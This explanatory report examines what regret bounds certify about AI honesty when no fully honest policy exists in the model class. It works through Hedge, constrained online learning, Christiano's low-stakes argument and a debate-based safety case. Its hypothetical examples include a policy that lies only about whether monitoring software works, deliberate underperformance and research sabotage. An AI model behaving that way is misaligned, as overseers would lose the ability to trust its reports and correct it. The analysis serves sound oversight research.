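# What a low-regret guarantee certifies when no honest policy is in the model class

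## What are regret, a policy class and an honest comparator?

Regret is a measure of performance in online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that keep learning while in use. It is the difference between a learner's total loss and the total loss of the rule in some fixed collection that does best in hindsight. A regret guarantee is a proof that this difference stays small. Some proposals for overseeing AI rely on such guarantees. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe, and part of the argument is a regret bound for training that continues during deployment. Such a bound shows that the learner does nearly as well as the best rule in the collection, but not that this rule is good. This limitation matters when the developer wants honesty and no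 rule in the collection is fully honest.

### The repeated game

The game lasts T rounds. In each round, the model receives an input, such as a question about a piece of research code, and answers it. An overseer (a person, another model, or a person working with models) assigns the answer a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means the overseer finds no fault. This is the measured loss, and it can differ from how bad the answer really is. A training step then updates the model before the next round.

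Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes a game of nearly this form. An adversary may choose any losses, so later rounds need not resemble earlier ones, but it must fix the losses before play begins. That condition fails when a model's answers influence which questions come next.

A policy is a rule that maps each input to an output. For a language model, this usually means the model with its weights held fixed, so a training step that changes the weights produces a different policy. The policy class Π is the set of policies the learner is compared with. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of all policies that a certain neural network architecture can represent. When Π is finite, N is the number of policies in it.

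The comparator is the policy in Π against which regret measures the learner's total loss, normally the one with the lowest total over all T rounds, which nobody can identify until the game is over. If ℓₜ(π) is the measured loss of policy π in round t, regret is

R_T = Σₜ ℓₜ(learner) − min over π in Π of Σₜ ℓₜ(π)

with both sums running from round 1 to round T. The comparator is one policy for the whole game, while the learner may switch from round to round, so regret can even be negative. What theorists usually want is sublinear regret, meaning that R_T grows more slowly than T and the average gap per round shrinks towards zero.

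An honest comparator is one that is both fully honest and useful. Usefulness matters because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out. The formula takes the minimum over the policies in Π, which need not include an honest comparator.

### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge is the standard algorithm for this game when Π is finite. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, credits it to Freund and Schapire. It keeps a weight for every policy and works as follows:

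1. Give each of the N policies a weight of 1.
2. When an input arrives, pick one policy at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and use its answer.
3. After the overseer has assigned the losses, multiply each policy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number, the learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights.

Suppose Π holds three policies, A, B and C, and η is 0.5. In round 1 their losses are 0, 1 and 0.5. The learner selects each with probability one-third, so its expected loss is 0.5. The weights become 1, 0.61 and 0.78, so the selection probabilities for round 2 are about 42, 25 and 33 per cent. In round 2, A and B each have a loss of 1 and C has a loss of 0. The learner's expected loss is 0.67, and the probabilities become roughly 35, 21 and 44 per cent. C is now the best policy in hindsight, with a total loss of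 0.5. The learner's total expected loss is 1.17, so its expected regret after two rounds is 0.67.

With a well-chosen learning rate, η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret satisfies

E(R_T) ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof, which Seldin leaves partly as an exercise, follows the sum of all the weights. The sum starts at N and shrinks faster the more the learner loses. Yet it can never fall below the weight of the single best policy, which is e raised to minus η times that policy's total loss. Putting the two facts together caps the expected regret at (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is the price of starting without knowing which policy to favour, the second the price of reacting too strongly to individual rounds, and the stated η balances them.

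For 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or just under 0.02 per round. Increasing the number of policies to a million raises the bound only to about 263, because it depends on N only through log N. With 1,000 policies and a million rounds, the bound per round falls below 0.002. None of these figures depends on how good the policies are, so replacing every policy in Π with a worse one would leave the bound unchanged.

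No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Seldin argues this using a game in which a fair coin decides every loss. Every learner and every individual policy then has an expected total loss of T/2. But the comparator is whichever of the N policies has the lowest total loss, and when N and T are large that total is about √((T/2) ln N) below T/2. The regret in this game is entirely due to luck, since every policy has the same expected loss.

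Step 3 also requires a lot from the overseer, who has to supply a loss for every policy in Π, including those whose answers nobody used. If the overseer grades only the answer given (bandit feedback), the learner has to estimate the missing losses. For an algorithm that does this, Seldin gives a regret bound of √(2KT ln N), where K is the number of possible answers in each round. K is enormous for free-form text, so a bound of this form would guarantee very little.

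Infinite classes need a different measure of size, since ln N is then infinite. For yes-or-no predictions, *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) recalls the classical result that sublinear regret is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension of the class is finite. That dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of questions for which every pattern of yes and no answers matches some rule in the class. Developers train language models by gradient descent, not by running Hedge over the possible weights, and the usual regret proofs for gradient descent need convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Hedge is useful here as an example where the guarantee does hold.

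### Realizable problems and agnostic guarantees

A problem is realizable when some policy in the class is perfect, which here means fully honest and useful. In the online game, the adversary need not choose that policy in advance. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) notes that the adversary may make up the data as it goes, so long as some rule in the class fits all of it by the end.

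A guarantee is agnostic when it holds whether or not the class contains a perfect policy. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) illustrates the idea with small decision trees, which sort cases by a short series of yes-or-no tests. Real data are usually too complicated for any small tree to classify perfectly, so the agnostic goal is to do almost as well as the best small tree. Hedge's bound is agnostic. Realizability, meaning that the class does contain a perfect policy, allows faster learning, but agnostic guarantees don't require it. A learner that meets an agnostic guarantee can still make many mistakes, because the best small tree may make many itself.

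Alignment researchers also use "non-realizable" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the class contains environments (hypotheses about how the world responds to the agent), and a non-realizable environment is one outside the class. Statisticians would call a class that leaves out the true environment misspecified. Low regret in every environment inside the class guarantees nothing about environments outside it. In the essay's example, every hypothesis in the class treats each observation as a random draw with odds set by the current action. The agent takes the worse of two actions as long as the observations follow a particular regular pattern, and switches permanently to the better action at the first deviation. Under every hypothesis in the class the pattern soon breaks, so regret is tiny,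 but in a world that always follows the pattern, the agent takes the worse action forever. The essay acknowledges that the example is contrived, but it shows that low regret inside a class need not carry over outside it.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Statistical learning theory also separates the limits of a class from the limits of learning. It mostly concerns a learner that trains once on a fixed sample and then faces new cases from the same source. The approximation error is the gap between the ideal policy and the best policy in Π, and the estimation error is the gap between that best policy and the learned one. More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error. A third part, optimisation error, arises when the training algorithm fails to find the policy that fits the sample best.

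Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, combine the three in one inequality. The amount by which the trained network's expected loss exceeds the ideal is, on average, at most

approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error

Their statistical error is the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between loss on the sample and true expected loss. The bound on estimation error counts it twice because the sample loss can be too low for the network that training picked and too high for the best network in the class at the same time. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes the usual tradeoff, in which a larger class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error because it makes chance patterns in the sample easier to fit.

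Regret gives a similar split between approximation and estimation error. The learner's average loss equals the comparator's average loss plus R_T/T. The second term is analogous to estimation error and shrinks toward zero over more rounds if regret is sublinear. The first term includes approximation error, which regret bounds do not limit.

### Two ways to lack an honest policy

An honest policy can be missing because the class cannot express it, or because training cannot find it. Kalai and colleagues make the same distinction for models that produce falsehoods. Either the model family cannot represent the concept well, or the family is rich enough but the particular model is a bad fit. Their example of the first case is the trigram model, a language model of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Two sentences begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and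 "He lost it and was completely out of", and the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both, so the model cannot tell the sentences apart. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when the two beginnings are equally common, every trigram model gets at least half the endings wrong, whatever data it is trained on.

In other cases, it is hard to tell from outside whether a model was unable to express the right rule or training did not find it. Asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, reliably gets 1. Kalai and colleagues suspect that V3 erred because it receives text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, which would suggest that it was unable to express the rule.

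Buhl and colleagues distinguish the two in their safety case. Two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides between them, in a game where answering honestly is supposed to be the best strategy. They claim that efficient models capable of playing this game near-optimally exist. They separately claim that the actual training process could find such models in a reasonable time, but they call their evidence for this "weak".

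The two failures affect different parts of a regret guarantee. If Π cannot express an honest policy, the bound may still hold, but the comparator is dishonest. If Π contains an honest policy that training cannot reach, the comparator is honest, but the bound fails because the real training procedure does not achieve low regret against it. Restricting Π to the policies that training can reach may restore the bound, but it removes the honest comparator, which turns the second failure into the first.

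### Two meanings of honesty

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers", which suits their setting because it covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and leaves out value judgements. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. A sincere statement of a false belief is inaccurate but not a lie. To test for lies, Ren and colleagues give the model a prompt that supplies a reason to misstate a fact. They then ask about the same fact several times without that pressure, treat a consistent answer as the model's belief, and compare it with what the model stated under pressure. They count evasive replies separately from lies.

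The two definitions can disagree in either direction. A model that reports a mistaken belief about a poverty rate in good faith is honest by Ren and colleagues' definition but dishonest by Buhl and colleagues'. If a model with the same belief tries to deceive, it may accidentally state the true figure, which reverses both classifications. Neither definition handles true but misleading answers well. Ren and colleagues test only for outright falsehoods, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating whether a paper contains untrue claims could miss subtly misleading ones.

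From here on, arguments about regret and oversight use "honest" in the first sense, because an overseer can at least try to score an answer for correctness, whereas a belief is not part of the output. The second sense matters for experiments that test whether trained models contradict what they believe, which this report calls "lying".

The dishonesty rate of a policy is the share of its outputs that are dishonest, whether or not the overseer notices. If a policy gives false answers in 10 per cent of rounds, and the overseer catches half of them and assigns a loss of 1 to those and 0 to everything else, the dishonesty rate is 10 per cent and the average measured loss is 5 per cent. Regret is calculated from measured losses, so only the second figure enters it. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors of judgement to average out over training and worry about systematic ones, such as claims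 that exploit a judge's biases. That seems right, because an overseer who reliably misses one kind of falsehood gives the policies that produce it too low a measured loss in every round.

Regret adds up losses over all rounds, so it can stay low even when a few rounds go very badly. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their case to a low-stakes setting, meaning a deployment in which any small number of bad decisions does little harm. They take this idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

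## What does low regret certify when every policy in the class is somewhat dishonest?

A developer cares more about a model's loss than about its regret. Since the learner's average loss is the comparator's average loss plus R_T/T, replacing R_T with the most that a theorem allows, written B(T), gives

learner's average loss ≤ comparator's average loss + B(T)/T

For Hedge, B(T) is √((T/2) ln N), so only the last term shrinks as the rounds go by. If the best policy in Π has an average loss of ε however long the game lasts, multiplying by T gives

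learner's total loss ≤ εT + √((T/2) ln N)

where the left side is an expectation over Hedge's random choices. The term εT is linear, so the harm that the bound allows grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Training once on a fixed sample has the same limitation. For that case, Li states the agnostic goal as an error rate within a small tolerance of the lowest in the class. If a developer then deploys the predictor for T rounds, the bound on its expected errors still includes T times that lowest rate.

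Some researchers define regret so that a poor class increases it. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, study problems such as choosing a route from records of past journey times. They compare the learned policy with the best policy of any kind, even if it is outside the class. Their regret bound therefore includes the shortfall of the best policy in the class, plus separate terms for estimation error. A learner that does nearly as well as the best policy in a bad class has high regret by their definition, but low regret and high loss by the one used here, so a claim of "low regret" means little unless the reader knows the comparator.

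### A class whose best policy is dishonest 2 per cent of the time

Suppose ln N is 100, which corresponds to about 10⁴³ policies, and the best of them is dishonest on 2 per cent of inputs. Suppose also that the overseer catches every dishonest answer and gives it a loss of 1, and gives every other answer a loss of 0. Total loss is then simply the number of dishonest answers. (Real overseers miss some, which makes matters worse.)

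| Rounds | Dishonest answers from the best policy | Most that learning can add | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4.00% |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 7,071 | 2.71% |
| 4 million | 80,000 | 14,142 | 2.35% |
| 100 million | 2,000,000 | 70,711 | 2.07% |

Increasing the number of rounds from one million to four million quadruples the class's contribution to the bound but only doubles the allowance for learning. The two are equal at 125,000 rounds, and after that the class accounts for most of the bound. At four million rounds, a learning algorithm with no regret at all would lower the bound by 14,142, while a class whose best policy was dishonest 1 per cent of the time would lower it by 40,000. In a long deployment, work on improving the class therefore lowers the bound more than work on improving the learning algorithm.

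### Scattered and concentrated errors

The harm done by 20,000 dishonest answers depends on what they are about, which regret does not measure. Suppose two policies each give 20,000 dishonest answers in a million rounds. Policy A has a 2 per cent chance of answering any question dishonestly. Policy B is honest except when someone asks whether the software that monitors the model is working. Those questions make up 2 per cent of the inputs, and B misleads the user every time. A and B have the same total loss, so a learner that behaves like B has the same regret as one that behaves like A.

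If A's slips are independent, users can protect themselves by repeating questions. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. This does not help against B, because all five answers are wrong. A's 20,000 slips also do separate damage, most of it presumably small, whereas B's answers all support the same false conclusion. A developer who trusts them leaves a broken monitor in place. Buhl and colleagues' low-stakes condition does not cover a policy that makes the same bad decision 20,000 times.

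An overseer can weight the loss by how much each subject matters, but has to know the important subjects in advance. Suppose a dishonest answer about monitoring has a loss of 1 and any other dishonest answer a loss of 0.1. A's total falls to about 2,360, while B's stays at 20,000. If Π contains A, a learner that meets the bound of 7,071 can no longer behave like B for the whole million rounds. But if every policy in Π misleads people about monitoring, perhaps because they all derive from one pre-trained model with that flaw, the new weights make the measured loss more informative but don't add an honest policy to Π.

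### Inputs and answers that the bound does not cover

A policy's total loss depends only on its answers to the T inputs that came up. Two policies that agree on those inputs have the same total loss even if they differ on every other input, so a regret bound can't distinguish between them. If training continues during deployment, the bound also covers the unfamiliar inputs that come up then, but only on average.

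That average still allows a long run of dishonest answers. In the million-round example, suppose the learner has given 20,000 dishonest answers after 990,000 rounds, the same number that the best policy will have given by the end. The learner's next 7,071 answers could all be dishonest and the total would still be within the bound. Freezing the model does not rule out such a run, because the bound applies only to a learner that keeps receiving losses and adjusting to them.

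A low-regret guarantee covers only graded answers, but random sampling can extend it to the rest. Suppose the overseer grades a random tenth of the million answers and the model cannot tell which ones. Running Hedge on the 100,000 graded rounds gives a regret bound of 2,236. Multiplying by ten bounds the expected regret over all million rounds at 22,361, about three times the bound with full grading. The 20,000 from the class is unchanged. If the overseer instead grades only one kind of question, for example those about code, the model can have low regret on those questions and still be dishonest on any number of the others.

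### What the bound still establishes

To turn the relative bound into an absolute one, a developer needs a figure for how dishonest the best policy is. The known total loss of any policy in Π will do, since the best policy's total cannot be higher. If Π contains an older model that is dishonest on at most 3 per cent of these inputs, the learner gives at most 37,071 dishonest answers in a million rounds. But the 3 per cent has to hold on the inputs the learner meets, and a test on last year's questions may not show that. Safety arguments that use regret bounds, like that of Buhl and colleagues, need such a figure from another source.

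Low regret is also evidence against one kind of deliberate underperformance. Suppose Π contains a policy that is dishonest 2 per cent of the time, and a model holds back so that it is dishonest 5 per cent of the time. After a million rounds, the model's regret is 30,000, more than four times the bound. A training process that meets the bound cannot produce this model, but it could produce one that is deliberately dishonest an extra 0.7 per cent of the time. The evidence is also only relative to the class, because if every policy in Π underperforms in the same way, the comparator does too, and regret can be zero.

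The bound is a ceiling and shouldn't be read as a forecast. A learner may do much better than every fixed policy, by combining them or by switching between them. Suppose Π holds three policies that answer yes-or-no questions, each dishonest on a different 2 per cent of inputs. A learner that gives the majority answer is never dishonest, and its regret after a million rounds is −20,000. (Hedge as described earlier picks one policy at random in each round, so it would still be dishonest 2 per cent of the time.)

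Hedge can miss most of the gain from switching between policies. Suppose one policy is fully honest for half a million rounds and then dishonest 4 per cent of the time for the next half million, while another does the reverse. Each gives 20,000 dishonest answers, but a learner that switched from the first to the second at half-time would give none. By then the first policy has given 20,000 fewer dishonest answers than the second, so Hedge keeps favouring it until that lead has almost disappeared, near the end. If all the policies are dishonest in the same rounds, the learner is too, so it can improve on them only when they fail at different times or on different inputs.

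### Why a limit differs from a loss

Sometimes a developer wants a limit, such as no dishonest answers about monitoring, however well the model does elsewhere. Adding a penalty to the loss doesn't enforce such a limit, because gains elsewhere can offset the penalty. If misleading a user adds a penalty of 0.2 but lowers the rest of the loss by 0.3, perhaps because users like the answer better, the policy with the lowest loss misleads users whenever it can. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) shows that with a fixed penalty, either the regret or the total violation of the limit can grow linearly with T. A larger penalty would make misleading users increase the loss in this example, but the developer has to know how large to make it, and regret bounds get looser as the largest possible loss increases.

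Constrained online learning instead measures regret and constraint violation separately. In each round, the learner chooses an action and then sees a loss function and a constraint function. The action violates the constraint if its constraint value is above zero. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint, and violation adds up the amounts by which the learner's actions exceed zero on the constraint functions. The goal is for both to grow sublinearly with the number of rounds. For a finite class of policies, an action can be a probability distribution over the policies, which makes the set of actions convex, as the theory requires.

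*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) proves that an algorithm can achieve regret of order √T and violation of order √T log T together when an adversary chooses both the loss and constraint functions. The algorithm runs an ordinary gradient-based learner on the sum of the original loss and a weighted constraint value. The weight rises exponentially with the total violation so far, so later violations are penalized more than earlier ones of the same size.

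The proof assumes that at least one fixed action satisfies the limit in every round, a feasibility assumption that Sinha and Vaze call analogous to realizability. Because this comparator never breaks the limit, its penalty is zero however large the weight becomes, and any penalty the learner incurs is a loss relative to the comparator. A comparator that was dishonest in 2 per cent of rounds would also incur the growing penalty, and this step of the proof would fail. Mixing policies does not create a comparator that satisfies the limit either. If a dishonest answer has a constraint value of 1 and an honest one a value of 0, a mixture satisfies the limit only when every policy it might choose is honest.

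Nearly all work in the field makes this assumption. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), on safe reinforcement learning, requires a safe policy to exist, though the learner need not know it, and calls this condition mild. Many results also require an action that satisfies the limit by some margin (Slater's condition), and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) calls a requirement of this sort standard. Older violation bounds were proportional to 1/margin, so they became useless as the margin approached zero. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) removed the need for a margin, but its comparator still has to satisfy the constraint.

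The condition is mild for a limit on transmission power, because a device can transmit nothing. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) caps the share of AI errors that escape review. The condition is mild there too, because sending everything to an expert, whom the paper assumes to be reliable, meets any cap. But for a model that has to be honest and useful on its own, assuming the condition means assuming most of what a developer would like to prove.

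In Sinha and Vaze's experiment on credit card fraud, a worthless model can satisfy the limit. The limit requires a neural network to assign every fraudulent transaction a fraud probability close to 1. Sinha and Vaze regard this as feasible because networks with very many parameters can fit their data perfectly, although their own network has only ten hidden units for 284,807 transactions. But the limit applies only to real frauds, so a model that called every transaction a certain fraud would satisfy it. The usefulness of a feasible comparator therefore depends on how well it performs on everything the limit leaves out.

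Even a feasible comparator may not be enough if the overseer's judgements are noisy. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) distinguishes two ways of counting breaches. Hard violation adds up every breach and gives no credit for rounds well within the limit. Budget violation is the largest total overspend across any run of consecutive rounds, and underspending within a run can offset overspending. If the constraint values alternate between −1 and +1 over T rounds, budget violation is 1 and hard violation is T/2. Budget violation suits a battery that can recharge. Hard violation seems to suit honesty better, because later honest answers don't undo an earlier lie.

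Aggarwal proves that budget violation can still be controlled under noise but hard violation cannot. The argument compares two situations in which a learner picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns more for higher numbers. In the first, the limit is always 0.5, but the overseer's readings are off by 0.3 in a random direction. In the second, the readings are exact, but the limit jumps between 0.2 and 0.8. The learner receives identical data in both. If it stays at or below 0.2, it gives up reward in the first situation. If it goes higher, it breaks the limit about half the time in the second. Over a million rounds, either its regret in the first situation or its hard violation in the second is at least 100,000. Some action satisfies the limit in both situations, so noise alone causes the problem here. A slightly weaker negative result holds even when the learner knows the exact distribution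 of the noise.

### When no policy satisfies the limit

One response is to relax the limit until some policy meets it. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) orders comparators by how strict their requirements are. The strictest must meet the limit with certainty in every round, the second must meet it in expectation in every round, and the loosest only has to stay within a budget over the whole game. A policy that is dishonest at random 2 per cent of the time fails the first test, but passes the second if the limit is relaxed to allow up to a 2 per cent chance of dishonesty.

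When the constraint functions are independent draws from a fixed source, Yu and colleagues guarantee low regret and low violation against a comparator that meets the limit in expectation. But violation now means dishonesty above 2 per cent, so the learner can give 20,000 dishonest answers in a million rounds without breaching the limit. Dishonesty can still grow linearly with the number of rounds, because the limit allows it. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2009 proof by Mannor and others that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear when an adversary chooses the constraints and the comparator only has to stay within a budget for the whole game.

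Sinha and Vaze also study what happens without their feasibility assumption, in a version of the problem that has constraints but no separate loss. They measure violation over the worst run of rounds, so good rounds can offset bad ones. One result assumes that some action satisfies the constraints in total over every run of S rounds. A rule of at most three dishonest answers in any 100 rounds has this form, with S = 100. Violation over T rounds is then at most of order √(ST), which is 10,000 when T is one million. Policy A, whose slips are random, would come fairly close to obeying such a rule, but Policy B would break it as soon as questions about monitoring arrived in a cluster.

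Their other result drops the feasibility assumption. If P is the violation of the best fixed action, the learner's violation is of order P^(1/3) × T^(2/3) plus a term of order √T. This is sublinear when P is. If P is √T, for example, the bound grows as T^(5/6). But if the best policy is dishonest 2 per cent of the time, P is 0.02T and the bound is about 0.27T, or 271,000 in a million rounds before constant factors. For a single yes-or-no honesty limit, treating dishonesty as the loss and running Hedge is far better, giving 27,071. Sinha and Vaze's method is meant for several constraints at once, because a single loss would let the learner trade them against each other.

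When there are several goals, a learner may be unable to guarantee doing as well as the best policy in hindsight. *Approachability in Unknown Games* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2014) considers a learner whose average results should end up inside a target region, such as low dishonesty together with high usefulness. If the region is out of reach, the natural fallback is to get as close to it as the best fixed mix of actions would have come in hindsight. The paper proves that no learner can guarantee this in general.

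In one of their examples, the learner has two actions and tries to keep the average of a single number near zero, where −1 might stand for an overcautious answer and +1 for an overconfident one. Suppose that in the first half of the game the cautious action yields −1 and the other yields +1. The learner mixes them equally and averages 0. In the second half both actions yield +1, so the learner finishes with an average of 0.5. Always taking the cautious action would have given an average of exactly 0, but that would not have been safe, because the game might have stopped halfway with the average at −1. Ordinary regret avoids this problem because total loss is a plain sum, so a bad round adds the same amount whatever came before it.

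Mannor and colleagues show that a weaker goal is always achievable. It allows for the worst way the opponent could have split the game into phases, and in this example it permits a distance of 0.5, which is what the learner got. They consider this goal too easy, because in both their examples repeating one well-chosen mix of actions always does at least as well and sometimes better. They therefore propose a family of harder goals that a learner can still guarantee.

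Another option is to judge a policy by its worst violation instead of the sum of its violations. *FAITH* (2026), a method for controlling physical systems, assigns each state a degree of harm. From states where at least one policy can avoid every unsafe state indefinitely, the method maximises reward subject to safety. From the remaining states, where a violation is unavoidable, it minimises peak harm, the most severe violation at any point. Applied to honesty, minimising peak harm would favour a policy with thousands of trivial slips over one that told a single disastrous lie. Regret, which depends on total loss, would favour the second policy if the slips added up to more loss than the lie.

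## Where do arguments for overseeing AI assume that an honest policy can be learned?

Constrained learning theory assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint. Arguments for keeping AI systems safe through continued training make a similar assumption, usually that training can find an honest policy. Paul Christiano states this assumption explicitly in his 2021 argument about low-stakes settings. Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case builds on his argument, divide the assumption into several claims, some of which have little evidence.

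### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Christiano wanted to study how to find a good training objective without also having to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. He thinks a low-stakes setting allows this. When the inputs change, a model may behave badly for a while, but developers can retrain it on the new data before the mistakes add up to much. His formal version uses three quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the model outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision.
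- ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to U.
- k is the retraining delay, so that training for a decision at step t + k can use all the data up to step t.

Let y[t] be the actual model's output at step t, and y*[t] the output of M*, an aligned model of competitive ability. If every decision were aligned, the result would be worth U[0](y*[0]). The actual result is worth U[T](y[T]), and regret is the difference.

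The derivation rests on the identity U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]). It holds because U[t](y[t]) already assumes that the decision at step t + 1 will be aligned. The intermediate terms therefore cancel in pairs (a telescoping sum), which leaves

U[0](y*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σₜ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

Suppose the expected value would be 100 if every decision were aligned. The first actual decision lowers it to 97, the second is as good as the aligned one and leaves it there, and the third lowers it to 95. The total shortfall of 5 is the sum of the losses from the three decisions. This turns a problem about long-run consequences into a sum of separate losses, which is the form online learning requires.

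If someone could compute U, a developer could use these gaps as the loss for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. With a convex loss and a fixed M*, regret would be O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant times ρk√T. Christiano makes this bound the target. For a million decisions (T) and a delay (k) of 10, the bound is 10,000ρ before the constant, or 1 per cent of the most that bad decisions could lose. With a delay of 1,000, it is 1,000,000ρ, which guarantees nothing because even the worst possible decisions could lose no more than that.

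He admits that nobody can compute U, since the best decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge, so he settles for doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation. He also admits that his M* can change from step to step, whereas ordinary regret uses one fixed comparator. He expects similar methods to work for a changing comparator, and would also accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training.

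The remaining gap is that neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano still expects a similar bound as long as M* is "easy" for SGD to find. This step of the argument therefore assumes that training can reach an honest policy.

### Regret against the best learnable model

Christiano has two replies to the worry about SGD. The first is that SGD's failure to reach the optimum affects unaligned models as well as aligned ones. He thinks developers really want a regret bound against the "best learnable model", and he finds the heuristic case for such a bound convincing. His second reply is that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why M* is not much harder to find than an unaligned model, which is more or less what a bound against M* requires.

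The first reply keeps the bound but applies it to the learner's shortfall from the best learnable model, L, instead of from M*. The learner's shortfall from M* is this amount plus L's own shortfall from M*, which the new bound doesn't limit. If L is dishonest at a constant rate, L's shortfall grows linearly with T, like the εT term for a flawed class, and eventually exceeds the allowance for learning.

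SGD also doesn't have to hurt aligned and unaligned models equally. It might easily find policies that tell overseers what they like to hear but almost never find one that tells them the truth. L would then be a policy that tells overseers what they like to hear, and low regret against it would be poor evidence of honesty.

The second reply leaves the burden on some other argument, which has to show that training can find M*.

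Christiano does not claim to have shown this, since he aimed to isolate one part of the alignment problem. He also warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. If safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, things could still deteriorate through individual steps that humans cannot understand. A shortfall that grows in proportion to T, like L's, allows this kind of deterioration.

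### Which hypotheses does the model compete with?

The same issue came up in comments on Christiano's research agenda, iterated amplification, which trains a model A on answers from Amplify(A), a slower but more capable system that calls A many times to answer a question. A commenter asked which set of hypotheses the regret was relative to. Christiano replied that there was no explicit set. When he says that a model "can learn to do X", he roughly means that it competes with a set of hypotheses that includes one that does X. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* instead uses an explicit comparison class, for example the class of humans, which may include algorithms that learn from data.

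The commenter then pointed out that regret bounds are relative to a class, while performance relative to the ground truth is what matters in practice, and asked whether someone also had to say how well the class performs. Christiano agreed that he would need to argue that some hypothesis in the class performs well, and said that this was what he meant by calling a task "not too hard".

He proposed to argue for it from two assumptions. The first, which developers can test in advance, is that models are good enough at certain concrete tasks whose difficulty does not increase as models become more sophisticated. The second is that machine learning can do something impactful in the world. He would then try to show that the subtasks needed to do the same thing safely are no harder, or harder only by an amount that the first assumption covers.

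The second assumption leaves a gap between doing a task and reporting honestly on it. A model might learn from thousands of examples to choose good experiments by intuition, even though training could not produce a policy that explains those choices correctly. Buhl and colleagues worry that, in debate, turning this kind of knowledge into deductive arguments might require enormous argument trees. Christiano expected his argument to stay fairly informal.

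He also answered the complaint that regret bounds only cover averages. If the task is to test whether another model is robust, a tester that fails 10 per cent of the time is still useful, because the developer can run the test again, and the other model need not fail on 10 per cent of its inputs. As with repeated questions, this works only if the tester's failures are not concentrated on one kind of flaw.

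The commenter also worried that learning might require an exponential number of graded answers. Christiano replied that the size of the hypothesis class matters only through its logarithm, and that the difficulty of exploration is a separate problem. Demonstrations from Amplify(A) could reduce that difficulty, since A would not have to find good answers by trying outputs at random. He expected to test this by experiment rather than prove it. But demonstrations can guide A towards honesty only if Amplify(A) is honest.

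### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. Debate trains the agent beforehand and continues to evaluate its actions during deployment. The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
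2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher figure, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The regret argument supports the third claim, while the first two have to supply the absolute error rate that regret cannot.

The first claim includes the assumption that an efficient pair of near-optimal players exists, where "efficient" means that one debater needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the other. Buhl and colleagues call for a mathematical proof as evidence, whichever debate protocol a developer uses. Such a proof concerns abstract algorithms of bounded size, so it would not establish whether a particular network can express them.

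The evidence that training can find the pair is that fast algorithms solve games small enough to write out as a table of payoffs, but debate is too large for that. Buhl and colleagues also say that they have no good evidence that SGD won't get stuck at a local minimum. They would look for diminishing returns to show that training has settled, but a model can also settle on a dishonest policy.

In a footnote, they give a continuous version of their overall claim, a regret bound of

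O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term is Christiano's. The second is linear in T, like L's shortfall.

The fourth claim therefore has to show that the remaining errors are tolerable. It depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, such as successful sabotage of a research project. Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the agent chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible. They propose calculating whether it could make Z errors in a single run. The simplest version compares Z with εn, where ε is the error rate and n is the number of actions in a run. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 per cent makes 10 errors per run on average, which looks safe if Z is 50.

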